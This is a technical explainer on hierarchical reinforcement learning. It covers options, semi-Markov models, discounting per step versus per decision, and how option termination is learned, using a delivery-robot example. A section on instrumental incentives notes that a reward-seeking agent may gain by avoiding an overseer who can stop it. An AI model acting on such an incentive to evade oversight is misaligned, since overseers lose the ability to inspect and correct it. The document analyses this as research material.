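# Temporal abstraction and hierarchical reinforcement learning: extending an agent's horizon and its instrumental incentives

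## Why long tasks are hard, and what counts as a horizon

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent chooses courses of action that last many steps. For example, it might choose "go to the lift" once instead of choosing each of several hundred small movements. Researchers use it mostly because ordinary learning methods do badly when a reward comes long after the actions that led to it. But an agent guided by a distant reward may also have an incentive to collect resources along the way, or to keep anyone from switching it off before the reward arrives. Whether hierarchy strengthens such incentives depends on what it means to extend the agent's "horizon", a word that covers at least three different quantities.

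### The basic machinery

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. In each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward, while the environment moves to a new state. A policy is the rule for picking an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The standard sum is the return:

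G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and makes reaching a goal sooner worth more. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy.

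Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a large building, and the shortest route takes 1,000 steps. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it hands over the parcel and 0 at every step before that. At γ = 0.99, the thousandth reward is weighted by 0.99⁹⁹⁹, so at the start the reward for delivery is worth about 0.00004.

If the delivery is the only reward, the best policy is still to deliver, because a return of 0.00004 is greater than zero. But a competing reward of 0.0001 on the first step, given only if the robot abandons the parcel, is worth more than twice as much as the delivery. Small differences in return are also hard to detect. Wasting one step at the start lowers the return by one per cent of 0.00004, which can easily be smaller than the error in an approximate value function.

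An agent can learn the value of a state by waiting until the episode ends and recording the return it received, or by updating its estimate after every step. The second method moves V(s), the estimate for the state just left, towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the state just reached. This is called bootstrapping, because the learner trains a value estimate on its own estimate for a later state. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the two. Bootstrapped targets vary less from episode to episode, but they are biased as long as the later estimate is wrong. In some environments, episodes are so long that limits on memory and computing rule out waiting for the end.

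### What goes wrong over 1,000 steps

The robot can't learn from the payment until it has received it by chance. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how long this can take. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest stands in the bottom right corner, and the agent reaches it only by moving right N times in a row. A policy that picks at random does this with probability (1/2)ᴺ, so it needs 2ᴺ attempts on average. For N = 50 that is about 1.1 quadrillion (the paper's "quintillion" is an error). Each move to the right also carries a small penalty, which discourages an agent that follows its current estimates from going that way. An agent that explores with a plan can find the chest within 50 attempts by going right wherever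 it has learnt which action does that and trying a random action elsewhere.

The grid is a harsh case because a single wrong move ruins the attempt, whereas a robot in a building can turn round. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019) gives a bound that suits this milder case. It bounds the difficulty of finding a distant reward by the time a random walk takes to visit every state. If the robot's route were a straight corridor, closed at the near end, and the robot stepped forward or back at random, it would need a million steps on average to reach the far door. That is better than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still a thousand times the length of the route.

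If the robot does make its delivery, the learning algorithm must work out which of its 1,000 actions deserve the credit. This is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues define it as estimating, from experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. In their example of a delayed effect, an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door the key opens. Picking up the key is worthless unless the agent later opens the door, so the value of doing so is hard to learn while the rest of the policy is still poor. Most methods also reinforce whatever happened shortly before the reward. The robot's last few metres of corridor would therefore get more credit than taking the right access card 900 steps earlier.

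Bootstrapping passes credit backwards slowly. If the table of values starts at zero and the agent makes one update after each step, in the order of travel, the first delivery changes only the estimate for the last step. The second delivery changes the estimate for the step before it. The payment doesn't affect the estimate for the first step until the thousandth delivery.

Errors also accumulate as value estimates are passed back along the route. Suppose every update's target is 0.0001 too high. Each estimate inherits the discounted error of the next one, so by the start of the route the total error is 0.0001 × (1 + γ + γ² + …), or about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The true value there is 0.00004. Raising γ to 0.999 lifts the true value to 0.37 and the total error to 0.06. But choosing well depends on the difference in value between actions, which is about 0.0004 for a wasted step, and an error of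 0.06 can swamp that difference unless it happens to be the same for every action. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) identifies this accumulation as a main reason why agents trained on recorded data stall on long tasks, even when the data leave nothing to explore.

### Three quantities called a horizon

The decision horizon is the number of decisions a policy makes during a task. A flat agent, which has no hierarchy, makes one decision per step, so the 1,000-step delivery takes 1,000 decisions.

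The discount horizon is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still carry weight, and it is usually measured as 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical treatment of ideal agents, and Murphy both interpret discounting by γ as assuming that the interaction has a 1−γ chance of ending at each step, so the agent can expect to last about 1/(1−γ) steps. The horizon in seconds depends on the length of each step. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds.

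The discount horizon is a soft limit, because at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps hold only about 63 per cent of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. At the same γ, covering 99 per cent takes 459 steps.

The training span is the period whose rewards count in training. It is usually one episode, a single run from a starting state to an end. Rewards after the span ends have no weight, whatever the value of γ.

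An engineer can change any one of these and leave the other two alone. The table does this for the robot.

| Version of the robot | Decisions per delivery | Discount horizon | Training span | Weight of the payment at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, γ = 0.99 | 1,000 | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 0.00004 |
| Ten-step behaviours, γ = 0.99 at every step | 100 | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 0.00004 |
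| Flat, γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 0.37 |
| Flat, γ = 0.99, training ignores everything after step 500 | 1,000 | 100 steps | 500 steps | 0 |

The second row uses temporal abstraction, which means treating a course of action that lasts many steps as one choice. The robot now picks a behaviour such as "ten steps forward" or "ten steps back", carries it out, and picks again. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical methods, gives two reasons this should help. An agent that commits to a coherent behaviour explores further than one that makes a new choice at every step, and it can assign credit to a hundred segments more easily than to a thousand movements. In the corridor, the improved exploration cuts the average number of steps to a tenth of what the robot needed before. Choosing at random between ten steps forward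 and ten steps back, it reaches the far door after an average of 10,000 decisions, or 100,000 steps.

The benefit of longer behaviours is easier learning. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, and a badly chosen set of longer behaviours can put the best route out of reach. Making fewer decisions also doesn't reduce how much a later reward is discounted, as long as γ still applies at every step rather than once per decision.

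Changing the discount factor γ alone can switch an agent from taking small immediate rewards to waiting for a larger one. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a planning agent could take a reward of 4 at every step or forgo it for a much larger one later. For γ up to 0.4, it took the small reward every time, for a total of 792 over the run. From 0.6 upwards, it waited for the large reward and earned 33,000. At 0.5, it did not consistently choose either.

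The switch can also happen within the range that practitioners use. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that values gathering information with one that plans for reward only. On two tasks that call for several observations before acting, the two agents behaved alike at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the information-gathering agent was ahead by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. No single γ is high enough for every task, because for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes.

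*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that separates the training span from the discount horizon, which are easy to confuse. Its gridworld has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of −1, and episodes stop after three steps. All the agents used γ = 0.99 and made one decision per step. One agent treated the time limit as the real end and could see how much time remained. It learnt to walk to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stay put. Another agent bootstrapped at the time limit, adding the estimated value of the final state. It learnt to head for the most rewarding goal, even from squares more than three steps away.

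The training span depends on whether the learner treats the cut-off as the end of all reward, not just on the length of an episode. Pardo and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. When the learner treated the time limit as final, the robot learnt to throw itself forward in the last moments and fall. When the learner bootstrapped past the limit, training episodes of 200 steps were enough for the robot to learn to hop for at least a million steps. The delivery robot could benefit in the same way from 500-step episodes, as long as some of them start far enough along the route for it to reach the door.

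### Incentives that a distant reward creates

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, say an incentive is present when a behaviour can increase the learner's performance. An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it helps obtain later reward. Charging the battery gives the robot no reward, but the robot can't deliver parcels with a flat battery. Instrumental incentives can also favour unwanted behaviour. Suppose an overseer, the person or system that judges the robot's actions and supplies its reward, sometimes stops it halfway for an inspection, and some of those runs never resume. Then a route that avoids the overseer has a higher expected return.

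A payment ten discount horizons away can still give the robot an incentive to charge, even though discounting multiplies its value by about 0.00004. Suppose the robot completes 80 per cent of its runs without charging and all of them if it charges first. A charging stop of d steps multiplies the value of the payment by γᵈ, so charging is worthwhile as long as γᵈ is above 0.8. That allows a stop of up to 22 steps at γ = 0.99 and up to 223 at γ = 0.999. The 1,000 steps to the door discount both options equally, so they don't affect the choice if the building offers no other reward. The incentive disappears if training ignores everything after step 500.

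This calculation doesn't depend on the number of decisions, but it assumes a policy that already maximises return, and a learner has to find that policy first. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and they warn that changing the training method can reveal it. A robot with a flat policy might never learn that charging at step 50 affects a delivery at step 1,000, while one that makes 100 decisions might learn this soon.

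A low discount factor does not reliably keep an incentive hidden either. Krueger and colleagues tested learners with γ = 0, for which only the next reward counts, in a game where giving up reward now brings more later. The basic learning algorithms took the immediate reward, as intended. Some stopped taking it once an outer training loop periodically compared several learners and replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest. Each learner's discount horizon was still a single step, but the outer loop selected learners based on later results. The effect of giving the delivery robot a hierarchy therefore depends on which of the three horizons governs its instrumental incentives, and whether the hierarchy has changed that horizon.

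## Defining options and discounting over the time they take

The delivery robot's discount horizon stayed at 100 steps even with ten-step behaviours, because γ applied at every step. Some hierarchical agents apply γ only once per behaviour. With the same γ of 0.99, ten-step behaviours then give a horizon of 1,000 steps. In the training equations, the two approaches differ only in the exponent on γ, but understanding its effect requires exact definitions of an extended action and its value.

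### The parts of an option

The usual definition comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* by Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999). An option has three parts:

- the initiation set, I, which holds the states where the agent may start the option
- the policy, π, which picks the actions while the option runs
- the termination function, β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent reaches.

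For an option that docks a mobile robot with its battery charger, the initiation set I could contain the states in which the charger is visible. The termination probability β could be 1 once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, and 0 everywhere else. The engineer then needs a docking policy only for states where the charger is visible.

A single action is also an option, with β = 1 in every state so that it ends after one step. An agent can therefore choose from a list that includes both "turn left" and "go to the lift".

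The delivery robot's "ten steps forward" option needs a small extension, because a termination function that depends only on the current state can't count steps. Sutton and colleagues allow semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination can depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Klissarov and colleagues mention an alternative without a counter, in which the option ends with probability 1/10 at every step and so lasts ten steps on average.

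The agent chooses between options using a separate policy, which maps states to options. The level that holds this policy is called the manager, and the level that carries out the chosen option step by step is called the worker.

### From a Markov to a semi-Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the expected reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

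Once an agent uses options, its next action depends on the current option as well as the state. A robot arm in a given position moves one way during "pick up the box" and another way during "put down the box". When an option ends, the manager chooses the next one from the state alone, so at that point the state is enough to predict the agent's next action.

Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP). An SMDP is like an MDP, except that its actions can take different amounts of time. Defining one requires, for each state and action, the expected discounted reward that accumulates while the action lasts, and the joint probability of the next state and the time taken to get there. For an option, the underlying MDP and the option's π and β determine both, because the option's course doesn't depend on anything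 that happened before it started.

The theorem is useful because standard planning and learning methods have been proven to converge on SMDPs, and these proofs also apply to an agent with options. The theorem requires each option to run to its end, and Klissarov and colleagues point out that the SMDP view fails if the manager can interrupt an option or combine several at once.

### What an option is worth

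To compare options, the manager needs to know how much reward each one brings and where it leads. The reward model gives the expected discounted reward from running option o from state s:

R(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ]

Here E is the expected value, r₁ is the reward on the option's first step, and k is the number of steps the option lasts, which can vary from run to run. The transition model covers where the option ends and how long it takes:

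P(s, o, s′) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(o ends in s′ after exactly k steps)

The sum runs over every possible duration k, and Pr is the probability of each outcome. Suppose "go to the lift" takes 10 steps with probability 0.8, and 20 steps with probability 0.2 because people are in the way. At γ = 0.99, the model's entry for the lift is 0.8 × 0.904 + 0.2 × 0.818, or 0.887. The entry is below 1, even though the robot is certain to arrive, because it includes the discount for the delay.

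The Bellman equation over options combines the two models:

V(s) = maxₒ [R(s, o) + Σ P(s, o, s′)V(s′)]

V(s) is the best expected return from state s for an agent that chooses only among the given options. The maximum is over the options available in s, and the sum is over the states s′ where option o might end. The equation has no explicit γ because R and P already include the discounting.

An agent without a model can learn the same values from experience. After each option ends, the agent moves Q(s, o), its estimate of the value of starting option o in state s, towards r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′). Here r is the discounted reward from the option just finished, k is the number of steps it took, and the maximum is over the options o′ available in the new state s′.

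For the delivery robot, these equations give the same return as the flat agent's step-by-step discounting. The route takes 100 ten-step options, and the payment comes on the last step of the last one, so that option's reward is γ⁹. Each of the 99 options before it multiplies the value by γ¹⁰, so the total is γ⁹⁹⁰ × γ⁹ = γ⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004.

### Why planning takes fewer iterations

Planning means calculating values from a model of the environment instead of learning them by trial and error. One simple method, value iteration, starts with a guess for every V(s). It puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get better ones, and repeats.

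Sutton and colleagues ran value iteration on a gridworld of four rooms joined by hallways, with γ = 0.9. A move went in the intended direction two times in three. The agent also had two options in each room, one for walking to each hallway out. When the goal was in a hallway, two iterations with single moves gave correct values only to cells within two moves of it. With the hallway options, two iterations found an optimal policy for the whole grid.

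*Approximate Value Iteration with Temporally Extended Actions* (Mann, Mannor and Precup, 2015) explains the speed-up by the size of the discount in each update. One iteration with single actions shrinks the largest error in V to at most γ times its previous size. If every option lasts at least d steps, the factor is γᵈ. At γ = 0.99, cutting the error to 1 per cent takes 459 iterations with single steps and 46 with ten-step options. Both cover about 460 steps, so the planning horizon is about the same, but the options reach it in a tenth of the iterations.

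The same thing happens in learning. With ten-step options and one update per option, the payment for a delivery affects the first estimate on the route by the hundredth delivery instead of the thousandth. Errors also build up over fewer updates, so targets that are each 0.0001 too high raise the first estimate by about 0.001 instead of 0.01.

An agent that has single actions as well as long options may lose the speed-up if its initial value estimates are too high. Suppose the robot is far from any reward and the initial estimate is V = 1 everywhere. A single step gives a new estimate of 0.99, and a ten-step option gives 0.904. The update takes the larger of the two, so the error shrinks as slowly as it would without the long options. When estimates are too low, taking the larger value helps because it favours the option that reaches a state with a higher estimate. Mann and colleagues prove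 their faster rate for sets that include both single actions and long options only over the iterations in which no estimate is too high. Hauskrecht and colleagues found that adding long options can even slow value iteration down if the initial estimates are too high.

Long options can help even if they are available only in some states. Suppose a near-optimal policy can always bring the agent, within four steps, to a state with a good ten-step option, and the value estimates stay too low throughout. The bound of Mann and colleagues then guarantees as much convergence after 100 iterations with these options as after 280 iterations with single steps.

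Each iteration may take more computation, though. Simulating a ten-step option usually means simulating ten steps, so the total work can stay the same unless a model of the option already exists. Options save more when most of the computation goes into fitting an approximate value function, since that happens once per iteration. The four-room grid was an especially easy case because an agent in a room had only two hallway options to compare, versus four single moves, and each option had only two likely end points.

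### What a fixed set of options leaves out

The V(s) in the Bellman equation over options is the best value achievable using only those options, which can be lower than the best value overall. For example, a robot that can move only ten steps at a time can't stop at a shelf 1,004 steps along a corridor.

Sutton and colleagues show this by moving the goal in their gridworld to the middle of a room. Planning with the hallway options alone could not solve the task, because no option ended at the goal. In the learning experiment, an agent with only hallway options could at best run back and forth between hallways until stray moves happened to take it to the goal. The hallway options helped it reach the goal sooner in the first episode, but in the long run it did worse than an agent with single moves.

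Mann and colleagues call the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy over options the abstraction loss. More planning can't reduce it. The theory guarantees that if the option models are correct, the agent will achieve the value it planned for, even when there is a better policy that the options can't express.

Adding the single actions back to the set removes the abstraction loss, since the agent can then express any policy. In the gridworld with the goal in mid-room, the first two iterations spread values one cell at a time. Once the values reached a hallway, the hallway options spread them faster, and by the fourth iteration they were nearly correct everywhere. However, the shortest option is now one step long, so the guaranteed convergence rate returns to γ per iteration unless the estimates start low.

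### Two ways for the manager to discount

All the equations so far use per-step discounting, which multiplies the value after a k-step option by γᵏ. The alternative is per-decision discounting, in which the manager multiplies later value by γ once per option, whatever the option's length.

The discount horizon follows from adding up the weights. With per-step discounting, γ = 0.99 and ten-step options, the manager's successive decisions have weights 1, γ¹⁰, γ²⁰ and so on. They sum to

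1/(1 − γ¹⁰) = 1/(1 − 0.904) ≈ 10.5 decisions

or about 105 steps. The flat agent's horizon is 100. The extra 5 steps come from counting every step of an option at the weight of its first. Within a ten-step option, the weights actually fall from 1 to 0.914 and add up to 9.56, and 10.46 decisions × 9.56 gives exactly 100 steps.

With per-decision discounting, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, and they sum to

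1/(1 − γ) = 100 decisions

which is 1,000 steps. A flat agent would need a γ of about 0.999 to have the same horizon. At the start of the route, the payment for the delivery has a weight of γ⁹⁹, or 0.37, instead of 0.00004.

The manager's choice can therefore depend on the discounting method, even with the same γ. If the robot can get an immediate reward of 0.1 by abandoning the parcel, it does so under per-step discounting but makes the delivery under per-decision discounting. Because the discount determines which later rewards are worth acting for, it also affects instrumental incentives.

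When all options have the same length, per-decision discounting is close to raising γ in a flat agent. When lengths vary, no constant γ in a flat agent has the same effect. Compare two routes to the same reward of 1:

| Route | Total time | Value with per-step discounting | Value with per-decision discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten options of 10 steps | 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Four options of 50 steps | 200 steps | 0.14 | 0.97 |

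A manager with per-decision discounting chooses the route that takes twice as long because it involves fewer decisions. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) derives this preference in tasks whose only reward comes at the end, and treats it as an advantage because longer actions carry the agent further between training updates and so improve exploration. The preference is a drawback if the engineer wants the parcel to arrive quickly.

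Discounting once per decision can also make an agent stop too early. *ProCredit* (2026) examines language models that work through tasks in turns, with γ applied once per turn. Each additional turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by a fraction 1 − γ, which is 5 per cent at γ = 0.95 and zero at γ = 1. Models trained with this discounting used fewer turns on easy, medium and hard tasks, and lost accuracy mostly on the medium and hard ones.

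*Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes both per-step and per-decision discounting for a lift controller that makes decisions at irregular intervals. Per-step discounting is supported by SMDP results and keeps the original objective, so the paper understates the case for it in saying that there is little theory to guide the choice. The case for per-decision discounting is mostly convenience, because an engineer can add up the rewards from each option, treat the option as one ordinary action, and use a standard learning algorithm unchanged.

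Discounting once per option is convenient, but it ties the objective to the length of the options. Going from ten-step to twenty-step options at γ = 0.99 extends the manager's horizon from 1,000 steps to 2,000. An experiment that compares the two lengths therefore also compares two objectives, unless the experimenter adjusts γ to compensate.

### Which discount published agents use

Both kinds are in use, and a paper may never mention which one it has chosen. The place to look is the target for the manager's value estimate. Suppose the manager makes a decision every n steps, and sₙ is the state at its next decision. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, train the manager towards

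r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + γQ(sₙ, g′)

where g′ is the manager's next choice. The rewards within the interval have full weight and the later value gets a single γ, so this is per-decision discounting. Park and colleagues use

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

which is per-step discounting. Their manager also bootstraps only once every n steps, but it doesn't value distant rewards any more than a flat agent with the same γ.

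The phrase "effective horizon" can make this difference easy to miss. When Klissarov and colleagues write that options give the agent a much shorter effective horizon, they mean that hundreds of steps become a few decisions. With per-decision discounting, the manager's decision horizon gets shorter while its discount horizon gets longer.

HIRO, a widely used two-level method, discounts per decision. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced it, sums the rewards between one goal and the next without discounting, then applies γ once to the value that follows. Both levels use γ = 0.99. The worker discounts at every step, so its discount horizon is 100 steps. With a new goal every ten steps, the interval that the 2019 study uses for HIRO, the manager's horizon is 100 decisions, or 1,000 steps.

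*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes another manager-and-worker design. Both levels discount rewards by a factor of γ for each step of delay, but they can use different values of γ. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards, the worker used 0.99 and the manager 0.999. The manager outputs a goal at every step, and each goal points towards a state ten steps ahead, but this ten-step interval does not affect the manager's discounting.

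The two managers therefore end up with the same horizon by different means:

| Part of the agent | γ | How often γ applies | Discount horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO, worker | 0.99 | every step | 100 steps |
| HIRO, manager with ten-step goals | 0.99 | every ten steps | 1,000 steps |
| FeUdal Networks, worker on *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.99 | every step | 100 steps |
| FeUdal Networks, manager on *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.999 | every step | 1,000 steps |

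The manager's longer horizon is easy to see in FeUdal Networks because the manager and worker have different values of γ. In HIRO, both levels have the same γ, so the settings alone don't show that the higher level looks further ahead.

Some FeUdal Networks have managers with shorter horizons. On most other Atari games, Vezhnevets and colleagues tried manager discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, which give horizons of 20 and 100 steps. On *Frostbite*, the best agent had a manager with the 20-step horizon.

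### Reading the discount horizon from the training equations

The following procedure gives an agent's discount horizon in steps. It works for flat agents as well as for managers and workers.

1. **Find the target that trains the value estimate.** The objective in a paper's background section may be different. Nachum and colleagues define the agent's goal in the HIRO paper with γ applied at every step, but train the manager with γ applied once per goal.

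2. **Add up the weights on the rewards in the target.** These are the rewards between the state whose value is in training and the later state from which the agent bootstraps. Call the sum W. Ten undiscounted rewards give W = 10, and ten rewards discounted per step at γ = 0.99 give W = 9.56.

3. **Find the total factor on the later value.** Call it g. For ten-step options at γ = 0.99, g is 0.904 with per-step discounting and 0.99 with per-decision discounting.

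4. **Calculate W/(1 − g).** Per-step discounting gives 9.56/0.0956, or 100 steps. Per-decision discounting gives 10/0.01, or 1,000 steps. If the target is a full return with no later estimate, as in the definition of G, use the exponent on each reward: one more γ per step means a horizon of 1/(1 − γ).

5. **If options vary in length, check whether the answer depends on the policy.** With per-step discounting it doesn't. With per-decision discounting, W is the average length of the options the manager chooses, and that can change as it learns. A manager at γ = 0.99 whose options grow from 10 steps to 30 has tripled its horizon without anyone changing a setting.

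6. **Check what counts as a step.** The Atari agents of Vezhnevets and colleagues repeat each action for four frames, so 1,000 steps are 4,000 frames of the game. When they moved a trained agent to a version without the repeats, they adjusted its discounts to match. To keep the same horizon in frames, γ = 0.99 has to become about 0.9975. For the language models in *ProCredit*, the unit is the turn, and γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 turns however long each one takes.

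7. **Compare the result with the training span.** If g = 1, the formula has no finite answer and only the training span limits how far ahead rewards count.

The procedure can give a long horizon even for an agent with no hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues (2019) also describe a flat agent that chooses an action at every step but learns from several rewards at once. Its target, as they write it, leaves the rewards undiscounted and applies γ once, to the value that follows. With three rewards per target and γ = 0.99, W/(1 − g) is 3/0.01, or 300 steps. An ordinary flat agent with the same γ has a horizon of 100 steps, so the two agents differ in their objective as well as in how they learn.

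For HIRO, the last item in the list matters most. Its navigation episodes last 500 steps, half the manager's discount horizon. The manager sets a goal every ten steps, so it makes 50 decisions per episode, and a reward during the last one still has a weight of 0.61 at the start. With per-step discounting at the same γ, a reward on the final step would have a weight of 0.007. Unless the learner bootstraps past the end of the episode, the manager accounts for rewards at most 500 steps ahead.

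## Deciding how long each option should run

HIRO's manager sets a new goal every ten steps, whatever the agent is doing. An engineer can instead give each option a time limit, train the termination function β, or let the manager interrupt an option that is going badly. This choice determines how quickly the agent can change course and how many decisions the manager makes. If the manager discounts once per decision, the choice also changes the discount horizon.

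### Four ways to end an option

The simplest rule ends every option after c steps. It needs no training, and the engineer knows in advance that a 1,000-step delivery will take 1,000/c decisions. But the option's length doesn't depend on what happens along the way. With c = 10, a robot that reaches a junction three steps into "ten steps forward" goes past it before the manager can choose to turn.

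The best interval also depends on the task. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) compared intervals of 5, 10 and 15 steps on a simulated cheetah, using a score that rewards fast learning as well as good final performance. An interval of 15 steps scored 14 per cent higher than 5 for running forwards, but 5 steps scored 12.5 per cent higher than 15 for running backwards. All three intervals worked well, so a fixed interval is a reasonable starting point.

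A time limit suits options that have a natural end but might not reach it. "Go to the lift" should end at the lift, but if a trolley blocks the corridor, a limit of 50 steps returns control to the manager. A constant chance of ending at each step avoids counting steps but makes durations vary widely. If that chance is 1/10, one run in ten ends after a single step and about 4 per cent last more than 30.

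A learned termination function can end an option where a new decision is useful, such as at a junction, even if the engineer doesn't know where those points are. If the engineer does know, a hand-written trigger may be enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists thresholds and event triggers among the termination rules in use.

Interruption leaves the options as they are but lets the manager reconsider while one is running. Without it, a robot on its way to the lift can't respond to an "out of order" sign until it arrives.

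### Why interruption doesn't make a policy worse

Suppose the agent is in state s, partway through option o. Q(s, o) is the expected return from running o to its end and then choosing options as usual. V(s) is the expected return from choosing a new option now. The agent interrupts o whenever Q(s, o) < V(s).

Sutton and colleagues proved that this rule never lowers the value of any state, and that it raises the value of every state from which an interruption might follow. To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt only its current option and must run all later ones to the end. Up to the interruption, it collects the same rewards as it would without the rule. From then on, it expects V(s) instead of the lower Q(s, o). The same argument applies to each later option.

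In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. The trip takes 600 steps if the agent runs every option to its end. If it can interrupt one option to start another, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route. In a second example, one option brings a moving mass to rest at position 1 and another at position 2. Getting to position 2 takes over 200 steps if the mass has to stop on the way, and 121 if the agent can switch options while the mass is still moving.

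The guarantee requires accurate values and fixed options. If the value estimates are noisy, the agent can switch options when switching brings no gain.

The proof also relies on per-step discounting. With per-decision discounting, an interruption adds a decision and therefore an extra factor of γ. For example, if γ = 0.99, continuing is worth 0.995 and a new option is worth 1, switching yields only 0.99. Under this discounting, the manager should interrupt only if γV(s) is greater than Q(s, o).

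### What the extra checks cost

If the manager checks for a better option at every step of the delivery, it makes 1,000 comparisons instead of 100 decisions, so it considers its choice as often as a flat agent does.

Sutton and colleagues say interruption adds almost no computation, because looking up values takes far less work than calculating them in the first place. That is true for a table or a small network. But Klissarov and colleagues note that choosing an option can also involve planning with a model or a long chain of reasoning by a language model, and the computation needed to repeat that at every step could outweigh the benefit of a better route. They describe a compromise in which the manager checks every k steps. With k = 5, the delivery takes 200 checks, and the robot may notice the sign on the lift up to four steps late.

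Long options can benefit even an agent that switches to the best option at every step. Sutton and colleagues point out that these options still speed up the calculation of Q, although the agent never follows any of them for more than one step.

### Why learned options collapse

The option-critic is a method that learns both the options' policies and their terminations from the task's reward. To train β, it uses the advantage of the current option:

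A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Training lowers the chance of ending o in s when A is positive and raises it when A is negative. This is the interruption rule, except that it permanently changes the options.

Liu and Jing (2026) explain in *When Do Options Help?* why this leads to one-step options. If V(s) is the value of the best available option, A can never be positive, so training can raise β but never lower it. An option that is even slightly worse than the best one in some state learns to end there. The best option has an advantage of zero, and ending it makes no difference because the manager picks it again. The return doesn't favour a long option over a series of short ones, since single actions are enough to express an optimal policy.

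Klissarov and colleagues describe another common outcome, in which a single option runs for the whole episode. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) observes that this kind of training favours only the best option and suppresses others that may be nearly as good. An option that performs better early on can therefore get most of the training and widen the gap.

To test whether learned terminations helped, Liu and Jing compared them with forcing every option to end after one step. In a four-room gridworld with a penalty for each move, going from one option to eight cut the expected time to the goal from 963 steps to 117 with learned terminations and from 963 to 123 with forced one-step options.

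The proposed explanation is that each option's policy had settled on wrong actions in many states, and additional options provided alternatives. Adding random actions during training allowed a single one-step option to reach the goal in 36.5 steps. When the only reward was at the goal, learned terminations shortened training episodes by 12 to 24 per cent with two options but lengthened them by 11 to 37 per cent with eight. In tests with neural networks, the effect of learned terminations had no consistent direction.

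### Charging for each switch

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) counters the collapse with a deliberation cost, η, a penalty applied whenever an option ends. The termination update then uses A(s, o) + η in place of A(s, o). Suppose the current option has a value of 0.50 and the best alternative 0.51, so the advantage is −0.01. Without the penalty, training would make the option more likely to end, but η = 0.02 raises the sum to +0.01, so training makes it less likely to end.

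Longer options spread the penalty η for choosing an option over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, this average is η for a one-step option (κ = 0) and about 0.11η for an option with κ = 0.9.

On Atari games, the agent's termination probability quickly rose to 100 per cent without the cost, and fell as η increased. In *Amidar*, where the player moves around a grid of paths, the agent with a deliberation cost kept the same option along a path and ended it at certain intersections. The scores also improved, up to a point:

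| η | *Amidar* | *Asterix* | *Breakout* | *Hero* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

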